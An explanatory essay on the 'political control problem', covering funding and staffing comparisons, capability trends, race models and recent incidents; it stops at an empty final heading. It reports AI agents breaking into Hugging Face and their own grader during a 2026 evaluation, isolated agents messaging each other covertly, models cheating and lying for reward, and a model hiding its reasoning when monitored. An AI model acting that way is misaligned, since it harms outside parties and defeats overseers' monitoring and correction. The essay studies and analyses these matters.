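# The political control problem: how AI safety research could keep pace with AI capabilities

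## What the political control problem is

The political control problem is how to arrange money, institutions and rules so that safety research shows people how to control very capable artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone builds it. It rests on the older, technical problem of building highly capable AI systems that do what people intend and that people can correct or stop. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. Safety research tries to understand, test and restrain those systems and to align them, which means giving them goals and behaviour that match what their developers and users intend.

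### The technical control problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the technical problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general fields. He thought one could appear quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which people build an AI system that is good at programming and AI research, that system builds a more capable one, and so on. In the policy debate of August 2026, for instance in Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, "recursive self-improvement" also refers more loosely to any use of AI to design better AI, and it is "full" only when no human takes part.

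Bostrom defined the control problem as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do" (quoted in Agar, 2016, *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*). A superintelligence could be dangerous without hating anyone. If its goal were to make people smile, it might do so by paralysing their facial muscles into a permanent grin. Confining it to a computer without network access may fail, because it could persuade a guard to let it out. People can set the goals of the early systems, but Bostrom expected a superintelligent descendant to resist any later change to its own goals, so the chance to correct a bad goal may not last. He therefore urged people to delay human-level AI until they had solved the control problem.

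Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, lay out the argument premise by premise. It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over human intelligence, and people may be unable to control such a system. A system's capability does not determine its goals (Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis"), so the uncontrollable system may have goals at odds with human values. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so even very different systems are likely to compete with people for those resources (the "instrumental convergence thesis"). It follows that people could build AI systems that threaten human existence. This conclusion is only about what is possible, and Vold and Harris put the probability very low. They add that a loss of control does not require a superintelligence, because a narrower system might be enough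 if it ran something as critical as financial markets or military decisions.

Some of the research on this problem is well defined. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists scalable oversight, which looks for ways for weaker systems to supervise stronger ones, and corrigibility, the property that lets an authorised user change a system's goals or switch it off.

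### Why a technical answer is not enough

Even if a method of control exists, somebody has to find it early enough, and developers have to use it. Vold and Harris report a case from a 2017 paper by Bostrom in which developers may fail to do so. Some safeguards may depend on the system's details, so engineers can build them only when the system is nearly finished. The leading developer must then stop to do the safety work, and in a close race, a rival who skips that work can take the lead. Developers face the same temptation to skip safeguards that make a system slower or less capable. A discovery in computer science might reduce the delay or the loss of performance, but it would not oblige anyone to wait for the safeguard.

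Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, propose judging a policy by how much effort, adjusted for quality, goes into AI safety along the path it creates. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) treats loss of control as hypothetical and says experts disagree widely about its likelihood, but warns that managing it could require substantial advance preparation.

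*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the relation between the two kinds of progress as a subtraction:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

The first quantity is the relevant capabilities of AI systems at time *t*, and the second is the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. The gap *G* widens whenever capability grows faster than control. The formula is schematic, since neither quantity has a unit, and a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate.

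Let *T* be the date on which a system with some dangerous ability first runs, and *S* the date on which safeguards good enough for that ability are ready. The political control problem is to ensure that *S* is no later than *T*. Suppose *S* were 2036 and *T* were 2031. Society could close the five-year gap by speeding up safety research, which would make *S* earlier, or by slowing capability research, which would make *T* later. A permanent ban on the ability is the extreme case of slowing, in which *T* never comes. *T* depends mostly on the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time and the few companies that train them.

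The two levers are connected, which complicates every remedy. Some safety research also raises capability, so it brings both *S* and *T* forward. For example, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes it as a key technique behind ChatGPT. Some safety research also needs capable systems to experiment on, so delaying *T* may delay *S* as well. Slowing capabilities helps only to the extent that safety research continues in the meantime.

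If *S* would come before *T* without deliberate effort, there would be no political problem. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) considers this unlikely because capability research has far more money and faces fewer institutional obstacles, but acknowledges that the relative speeds remain uncertain.

The phrase "political control problem" has no agreed origin, and similar divisions go by other names. Vold and Harris treat the control problem as a risk of accident and discuss competitive races separately, as a "structural" risk that makes the accident more likely. Allan Dafoe's research agenda for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford separates questions about the "technical landscape" from questions about "AI politics". He calls the task of devising norms, policies and institutions for advanced AI the "AI governance problem".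 That task is broader than the political control problem because it also covers how the world should use AI that is under control.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom described a strategy that uses both levers twelve years before his book, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He called it differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangerous ones. Nielsen (2024) reprints the passage with a commentary in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bostrom argues that in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, nobody can fully enforce a ban on a commercially valuable technology, and with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But people do have some influence over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over their order.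 He therefore thinks they should, for example, push ahead with vaccines, sensors and diagnostics, and hold back biological weapons as long as they can.

According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, Bostrom offered this as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. He applied it to AI in 2014. The philosopher Toby Ord took it up in *The Precipice* (2020), reasoning that even where people cannot prevent a risky technology, they may be able to speed up protection against it. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggested in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that if automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk, governments should give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer.

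The main difficulty is steering the order in which technologies arrive. Many laboratories develop them under no common authority, and Bostrom remarks that how much "we" can affect depends on who "we" are. A sceptic may call the attempt futile because somebody will eventually develop whatever is feasible. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea, reports that Bostrom discusses this objection and rejects it. Even if the sceptic is right about the eventual outcome, the dates remain open, and the comparison of *S* with *T* depends on dates.

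Steering also seems to have worked in some cases. Nielsen thinks that public opposition made certain kinds of nuclear technology so expensive that nobody developed them, even without a direct ban. He also points to ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and which the United States pressed in 2018 to restrict its sales to China. Opponents of nuclear technology could target costly plants, and the United States could put pressure on a single supplier. Whether AI development can be steered in a similar way depends more on chips and data centres than on ideas.

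Nielsen worries that people often cannot tell which technologies are protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but many analysts thought it would make a first nuclear strike more tempting. Vaccines can help an attacker who has immunised his own side. Bostrom changed his own classification of AI. His 2002 paper placed superintelligence among the technologies to promote, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology, but by 2014 he wanted to delay it. Nielsen recommends that independent people regularly re-evaluate such classifications. He also restates the alignment problem as one of getting a liberal society to give strong priority to protective technology while keeping its liberal values, which is close to the political control problem.

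### Collingridge's dilemma

To steer a technology away from harm, people need to know what harms it could cause, and David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that this knowledge tends to come too late. People can easily change a technology's course while it is young, but they cannot yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

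In 2014, no AI system existed on which anyone could test Bostrom's fears. By mid-September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, AI systems from several companies had carried out cyberattacks on outside parties. In the best known, the "Hugging Face incident", a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked an AI startup. These attacks provide some of the evidence that was missing in 2014. Meanwhile, companies have invested enormous sums in the technology, and American companies, the American government and China disagree about what to do.

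Collingridge's remedy was disciplined trial and error: keeping decisions decentralised, building flexible technologies, changing them in manageable steps, and learning fast while mistakes are still easy to correct. This is sensible for most technologies, but it assumes that people survive the mistakes and have time to act on them before the next generation arrives. Recursive self-improvement would shorten that time. People who profit from an entrenched technology normally resist changing it, and if Bostrom is right, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would resist too.

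The dilemma has exceptions, however. According to the summary of a preprint on differential technology development, the strategy can still help late in the spread of some harmful technologies. Low-emission energy, for example, is displacing fuels that whole economies already depended on. A late remedy works best when harm builds up gradually, so it would be less help against a sudden loss of control.

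### Totschnig: coexistence instead of control

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig expects superintelligence to pose a political problem, which is how to coexist peacefully with other intelligent agents when each side can hurt the other. Writers on the subject have generally treated it as a technological problem of controlling what the machine will do. He thinks this framing is probably mistaken because it rests on questionable assumptions about how intelligent agents behave, and because trying to control the machine could provoke the catastrophe that control is meant to prevent.

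Totschnig uses "political" to mean relations between people and machines, while the political control problem is about relations among people. Much also depends on each side being able to hurt the other. Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate depends more on humans than on themselves, and gorillas have nothing to bargain with. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a forum essay on historical analogies, similarly notes that the stronger party has often dictated the terms. Such analogies are weak evidence about machines that people design, but they do show that mutual vulnerability has to be argued for. It might hold for a while if many AI systems gained power gradually, but it would not hold against a system with a decisive advantage.

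A settlement also needs a partner whose commitments people can check. Christiano and Wiblin say current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. An agreement with such a partner would be only about as reliable as people's ability to detect breaches, and detecting breaches is already a large part of safety research. Totschnig may well be right that some safeguards would provoke conflict, which is a reason to choose among them carefully. But people would still need to work out terms of coexistence by *T*, the same deadline as for methods of control, before the machines became the stronger side.

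### Agar: a problem we can expect to solve

Agar accepts the framing but disputes the alarm. He says Bostrom conflates two claims. Agar grants the first, that people could do little about a superintelligence that formed the goal of exterminating humanity. The second is that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence with that goal, and he thinks Bostrom's thought experiments don't support it.

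Agar then distinguishes unsolved problems we can rationally expect to solve from those we cannot. He supposes that nobody in early 2016 could build a car battery with a range of 600 kilometres, but engineers knew roughly where the solution would come from. Nobody has any such idea of how to fetch a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous. Agar considers the control problem to be of the first kind. He argues that the solution will come from progress in AI, so delaying that progress delays the solution.

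Agar's reason is that agency, the capacity to form plans and carry them out, comes in degrees. Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name a New Zealand city but could not plan a trip there. He argues that the first machines to act for themselves will be clumsy, so people will notice their malicious or mistaken acts and have many chances to reprogram them, somewhat as parents correct a child. As the machines become less clumsy, they will also act as checks on one another. Agar admits that nobody has a solution yet and that some risk exists, but he considers it small enough for the expected benefits, in cancer research for example, to outweigh it.

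Ten years later, he looks right that change would be gradual. Agents have improved by stages, and people caught and studied the attacks of 2026. The Hindustan Times interprets an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as nearly admitting that his company's incidents were avoidable errors. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in the Breakthrough Journal in November 2026, takes a similar view. It disclaims any expertise in AI, but argues that there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition and that the workable remedies will probably be more familiar than either side in the debate supposes.

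Agar relied on programmers correcting faults by rewriting the offending lines of code, and this has gone less well. According to Christiano and Wiblin, models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and none of the available fixes is reliable yet. The Hindustan Times reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, can fill its written reasoning with irrelevant text while it works out the answer to a question. In some safety tests it hides much of its reasoning, most of all when told it is being monitored. Chances to correct a system are less useful if its faults become harder to see. Agar also predicted that agents would check one another, but in one case, the Hugging Face incident, they did the opposite and used message boards to communicate secretly.

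In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues instead that the control problem cannot be solved, and that AI can be made safer but never completely safe. He notes that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the problem is solvable. If he is right and a society insists on complete safety, *S* never arrives and the society can only slow down or abstain. If it accepts some risk, as it does with other technologies, his argument allows that safeguards could still be good enough.

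Even if Agar is right that a solution will come, that is no reason to think it will come in time. If a better battery arrives ten years late, drivers just have to charge more often until then, but a method of control that arrives after the system that needed it may be useless. His claim that delay postpones the solution is stronger, because some safeguards do depend on having advanced systems to study. But Bostrom's 2017 case also assumes this, since its developer has a nearly finished system and needs time to make it safe. Agar's claim is a much stronger objection to stopping early, when there is little to study, than to stopping at that stage.

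## How far safety research trails capability research

People who say that safety research lags behind capability research usually mean one of three measures: inputs (the money, people and papers that go into each field), outputs (the problems each field solves) or adequacy (whether existing safeguards are good enough for the systems that companies run today). Most published figures concern inputs because they are the easiest to count, but adequacy determines whether safeguards arrive before a dangerous system does. A field may solve its problems with little money, or solve problems steadily and still fall short of what the newest systems require.

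### Money

Eleven grant-makers gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and are forecast to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Both totals are sums of the entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest for grant-seekers and grant-makers. Many entries are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. One large entry for 2026 is a half-year figure doubled. Most of the increase comes from long-standing funders rather than new donors.

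The totals leave out large sums from governments and AI companies. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's research directions, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, and venture investors have put about $268 million into safety startups. AI companies also pay many safety researchers directly.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. That sum is about 400 times $1.8 billion.

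The true ratio could be far from this. If governments and companies together spent twice as much on safety as the grant-makers do, total safety spending would be about $5.4 billion. The $725 billion is also only a rough measure of spending on capability research. It covers buildings, chips and power, much of which serves customers, and it omits researchers' salaries and every company outside the four. If only a tenth of it supported capability research, the ratio would be $5.4 billion to $72.5 billion, or about 7%. The ratio could also be lower. Mint's *Who's really making money from the AI boom?* cites a projection by the research firm Gartner of $2.52 trillion in worldwide AI spending in 2026, and the grant-makers' $1.8 billion is 0.07% of that.

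The "twice" and the "tenth" are assumptions. The highest of these ratios is a hundred times the lowest, so the answer depends heavily on definitions. Even at 7%, spending on capability research would be more than thirteen times spending on safety research.

Announced pledges make the ratio harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that funding for resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI, is small compared with investment in AI. The largest item it lists is $25 billion that the OpenAI Foundation pledged to a group of causes that includes AI resilience. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts the foundation's AI safety grants for 2026 at $250 million, 1% of the pledge. Among the smaller sums, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, offered seed grants worth up to £4 million in total.

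### People

The *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated in September 2025 that the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time people worked on AI safety. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The same analyst estimated a total of 400 for 2022.

Readers of the analysis pointed out that it counts only people at organisations known for AI safety. It misses academics who do the same work without the label, and one critic suspected that it also misses much of the work in Chinese institutes. The analysis also overcounts in places. An employee of a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant, and the technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

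In March 2026, Olson argued in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that AI companies' staffing does not match their statements about safety. According to the version that Mint published, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the data firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. These companies had more than 11,000 employees between them, so by this count safety staff made up at most 3.4%.

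Glass.ai attributed 119 of the 373 to Anthropic, where the 2025 analysis had counted 40 technical researchers. The counts were made six months apart, but most of the threefold difference probably comes from different definitions. Glass.ai included temporary fellows, people who look for software flaws in return for rewards, and staff who try to protect users' mental health. Anthropic objected that even 119 was much too low because all its main teams do safety work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low, and none of the three companies supplied a better number.

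Some evidence suggests that the staffing gap between capability and safety research is widening. The *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* found that technical safety staff had grown by about 21% a year. In a comment on the analysis, a reader estimated that capability research was growing by 30% to 40% a year, because OpenAI's staff had grown tenfold since 2021 and the number of machine-learning papers had doubled every two years. If capability staff grow by 35% a year and safety staff by 21%, the ratio of safety to capability staff halves in a little over six years. The comparison is rough, since a company's staff includes salespeople and lawyers.

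### Papers

Safety's share of published papers has been rising. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify the papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. *Brainrot* (2026) covers fewer conferences but uses a broader definition of safety. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory counted articles across all AI research up to 2023.

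| Count | Papers covered | What counts as safety | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles worldwide with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | Anything commonly linked to AI safety or security | About 2% over the period |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 papers at ten conferences | Work to align, interpret or secure highly capable systems; not ethics or general reliability | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
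| *Brainrot* | Leading machine-learning and language conferences | A broad set of risks, with hazardous information the largest topic | About 9% in 2022, 12% in 2025 |

The counts differ more because of what they cover than because of any disagreement about the field. *Brainrot* finds more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025 alone, almost as many as the 2,182 that Silva and Oduro find in six years. ETO uses a very broad definition but finds the smallest share, because its pool includes much work that would never appear at a leading conference and its count stops before the recent growth. The trend within one count is more reliable than a comparison between counts. Silva and Oduro apply the same definition to every year, and by that definition safety's share grew about thirteenfold.

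Silva and Oduro dispute the field's definition of "safety", which they argue leaves out racial discrimination and other harms that people already suffer. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Counting much of AI ethics as safety research, as their criticism implies, would change the ratio.

The paper count and the headcount seem to support opposite conclusions, but they can be reconciled because they cover different people. The headcount covers only organisations dedicated to safety, so it leaves out someone at a university or another company who publishes one safety paper a year, while the paper count includes that person's work.

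None of these inputs is a good guide to results. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers, receives about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Governance has fewer publications than its funding would predict. If grants predict research activity this badly, they are unlikely to predict solved problems much better. Equal progress in safety and capabilities also would not require equal spending, because training a frontier model requires a large data centre, while a small team may be able to devise a useful safeguard.

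### What capability trends show

The output of capability research is comparatively easy to track. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes, and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. By May 2026, its figure for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its test set has too few tasks that are hard enough.

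In January 2026 METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019–2025. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) put the doubling time at about four months for a stricter version of the measure that requires the model to succeed 80% of the time. The tasks come mostly from software and related technical work, so these figures do not describe everything a model can do.

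Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single index. On that index GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 167. Epoch estimated that the best score had recently been rising by about 14 points a year.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) dispute METR's claim that AI capabilities are growing exponentially. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to METR's data and found that the steepest point had already passed. They also built a model in which a system's basic ability and its ability to reason improve at separate rates, and it too predicted a slowdown in the near future. They say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

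Their general warning is fair, since several curves can fit the same few points. But their own curve has not matched later results well since they published it in February 2026. Gains should shrink past the steepest point of an S-curve, yet the rise from 214 minutes to at least 16 hours took about seven months and was several times larger than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) claims the opposite, that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026 because AI systems now help to build their successors. Epoch's index does not yet show such a jump. It rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, only slightly above its recent trend. METR's measure cannot show whether progress has sped up, because its tasks are too easy for the newest models. The evidence therefore supports fast and fairly steady growth better than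 either a slowdown or a sudden acceleration.

### Why safety progress is harder to measure

Safety research has no equivalent of the time horizon. It has benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, but a better score may have little to do with safety research.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. It combined the results of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. The score was the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of test results that captures the most variation between models. Many safety benchmarks tracked this score closely. TruthfulQA, for example, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and more capable models tended to do better on it even if no one had worked on their safety. The pattern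 differed on other benchmarks, such as a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, where knowing less counts as safer and more capable models did worse.

A company could therefore train a larger model, watch its safety scores rise and present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing". A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect whatever the cause, but improvements that come with greater capability cannot show that safety research is keeping up. The models Ren and colleagues studied are now old, and the exact correlations may have changed. The problem still matters because Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. If many of those metrics partly measure capability, a growing number of papers with improving scores may reflect less safety progress than it appears to.

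Later work has also found problems with tests for dangerous behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself. Three reviewers assessed whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and produced findings that would hold in real use. No study did well on the last criterion. The review rates loss of control as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of a loss of control.

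Small choices in scoring can change the verdict. For situational awareness, the property among the eight that covers a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, the evidence led to a rating of "highly implausible" under strict scoring and could lead to "weakly plausible" under generous scoring. This is partly because researchers struggle to tell self-knowledge from memorised text. The studies also cover models only up to mid-2025. More effort will not remove all of these limits, since a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities might itself be dangerous.

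Safety research lacks a good series of measurements, so assessments of its state rest largely on expert judgement. In lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano described the available fixes for cheating and deceptive models as "promising but partial". He leads the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical alternative in case today's methods fail completely. He therefore knows the weaknesses of those methods well, but he may also be quicker than others to expect that the alternative will be needed. His judgement is consistent with steady progress in safety research, but it gives no reason to think that this progress keeps up with a capability measure that doubles every few months.

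### When a widening gap matters

Even a reliable comparison of outputs would not show whether safeguards are adequate. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki define *G* as the gap between capability and control, and explain why growth in that gap would not show it either. If safeguards start with a comfortable margin, the gap can widen for some time without endangering anyone, while a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe. Danger also depends on how a system is deployed. A fairly limited system can be hard to control if people use it at a very large scale or connect it to important decisions, and a highly capable one may do little harm if its developer restricts what it can reach. Judging adequacy therefore requires looking at what particular systems are allowed to do, and at whether people can notice a dangerous process and stop it in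 time.

### The incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, was an unplanned test of this. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into its systems during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Amodei stresses that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task, and that the agents also tried to break into the "grader", the program that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

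METR published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers.

Several safeguards failed together. The agents could communicate with one another and reach outside systems, and monitoring did not stop them in time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

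Other companies have had similar incidents. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, in incidents dating back to April. Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly. Amodei, who heads the company, says such incidents across the industry have been less severe than the attack on Hugging Face, but thinks every frontier company should act as if that attack had happened to it.

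These cases are better evidence of whether safety research is adequate than any spending ratio, but they do not all show a shortage of research. Engineers have long known how to isolate a computer system, so configuring the tests more carefully might have prevented these breaches without any new discovery. Research can contribute more by explaining why agents attacked targets that nobody had given them, since a developer cannot rely on perfect isolation every time. The incidents also do not establish a failure rate, which would require knowing how many similar tests ended without trouble.

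The safeguards of July 2026 did not keep the agents inside their tests or let OpenAI find out promptly what had happened. The agents did little damage, but that may have been due more to the limits of their abilities and aims than to anyone's control over them. Christiano argues that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Those exceptions are very large, and METR's finding about the scoring suggests that the agents had a much narrower aim. But a narrow aim was enough to produce an attack on an outside company, so the lack of a larger ambition is only partly reassuring.

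Amodei's main concern is an equally misaligned but more capable swarm. He wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast is a personal judgement rather than the result of a model, and he runs a competitor of OpenAI and was arguing for slower development. By September 2027, people should be able to tell whether AI systems have acquired that ability and whether the safeguards against it have improved.

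## Why competing developers may spend too little on safety research

A company that trains frontier models has good reasons to pay for some safety research. Its customers want reliable products, and a scandal would reduce sales. But it will normally stop paying once further research costs more than the company would gain, even if the work is still worthwhile for everyone else. Suppose a safety project costs $100 million and prevents $400 million of expected losses, of which $250 million would fall on the public and $30 million on each of five AI companies. The five companies would profit if they shared the cost, but a company that paid for the project alone would lose $70 million.

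### Spillovers, fixed costs and outside victims

Trout (2025) applies this reasoning to frontier AI in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Safety research mostly produces ideas and algorithms, which rivals can copy far more easily than a data centre. Economists call such benefits to others spillovers. Trout expects them to discourage exploratory work most, such as attempts to build systems with provable safety guarantees, because this work is expensive and may require scientific breakthroughs. He works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in some of his conclusions, but the economics he relies on is standard.

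Research costs are also largely fixed. A company has to pay to develop a safety method before it can sell anything that uses it, and the development costs the same for ten thousand customers as for ten million. When more competitors divide a market, each has fewer sales over which to spread that cost. These are reasons to suspect underinvestment, but they do not measure it. Trout notes that studies have had mixed results on whether competition reduces spending on pollution control, a similar expense in other industries.

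Developers have more financial reason to fix faults that harm their own customers. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot can switch to a competitor, so a developer that ignores the fault loses money. But if a model escapes during testing and breaks into other companies' computers, the victims may never have been the developer's customers, in which case they cannot take their business elsewhere. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents in an evaluation rather than from a product on sale. Trout considers such accidents the most neglected when they are also rare and very large.

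Even where customers bear the harm, the company that builds the model may spend too little on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits, since lower accident costs help each agency take business from the others. The provider may still spend too little, because the fees it negotiates do not reflect the full value of its safety work to the agencies. Tsoy's analysis covers only minor errors, the kind markets should handle best.

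### Safety research that pays for itself

Some safety research helps companies sell products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots more useful as well as better behaved, and Trout points out that companies have refined it extensively. He expects the same of work on "hallucinations", the false claims that language models present as fact. A company that eliminated them would have a large commercial advantage, because unreliability keeps customers from using the models for important work.

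Preventing a disaster that probably won't happen this year offers no such advantage. Trout argues that companies neglect this work, citing reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority than it had. Fewer answered "much more" when the question listed biased decisions among its examples of safety research. He infers that they considered catastrophic risks especially neglected, but the change of wording is weak evidence for that.

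An outside assessment from the summer of 2025 suggests a similar pattern. The best grade for "existential safety" in the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, was a D, for Anthropic (reproduced in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie, 2025). This category covers companies' strategies and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The grades reflect the compilers' judgement and are more than a year old. They measure preparedness rather than spending, so a company could also get a poor grade because the problem is hard.

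Commercial incentives therefore probably produce a good deal of safety research, but they favour research that improves the product. That research is also the most likely to bring dangerous capabilities closer, as work on human feedback did.

### A race in which safety costs speed

So far, safety research has brought a poor return to the companies that pay for it, and in a race it may also cause a company to lose its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

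A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. When enmity is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all capabilities are public, and that the leading team is ahead of the next by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. By doing so it would win a project with a chance of success just under *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. It has no reason to overtake as long as

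$$s - \Delta \le s(1-e), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if that fraction is above 1.

If losing is as bad as disaster (*e* = 1) and the lead is 0.3, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without being overtaken, so the risk of disaster is 0.7. If the leader chose 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.2. It would do so because it prefers an almost one-in-five chance of its own success to the leader's success, which it values no more than disaster. If the leader chose 0.3, the second team could overtake only by abandoning safety altogether, which would make disaster certain. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, and the risk falls to 0.4.

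Leads vary, so Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A higher μ means that differences in capability matter more compared with what a team can gain by skipping precautions. For an enmity of 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 |
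|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

With one exception, more teams make the race more dangerous, because the top two are then likely to be close in capability and the leader has little room for caution. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high enough. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

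More surprisingly, safety is highest when no team knows how far along anyone is. A team without that knowledge can expect only a modest gain from cutting safety a little, whereas a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. But companies should not necessarily hide their progress. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can undermine trust and so make agreements between teams harder to reach.

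### How far the race model applies

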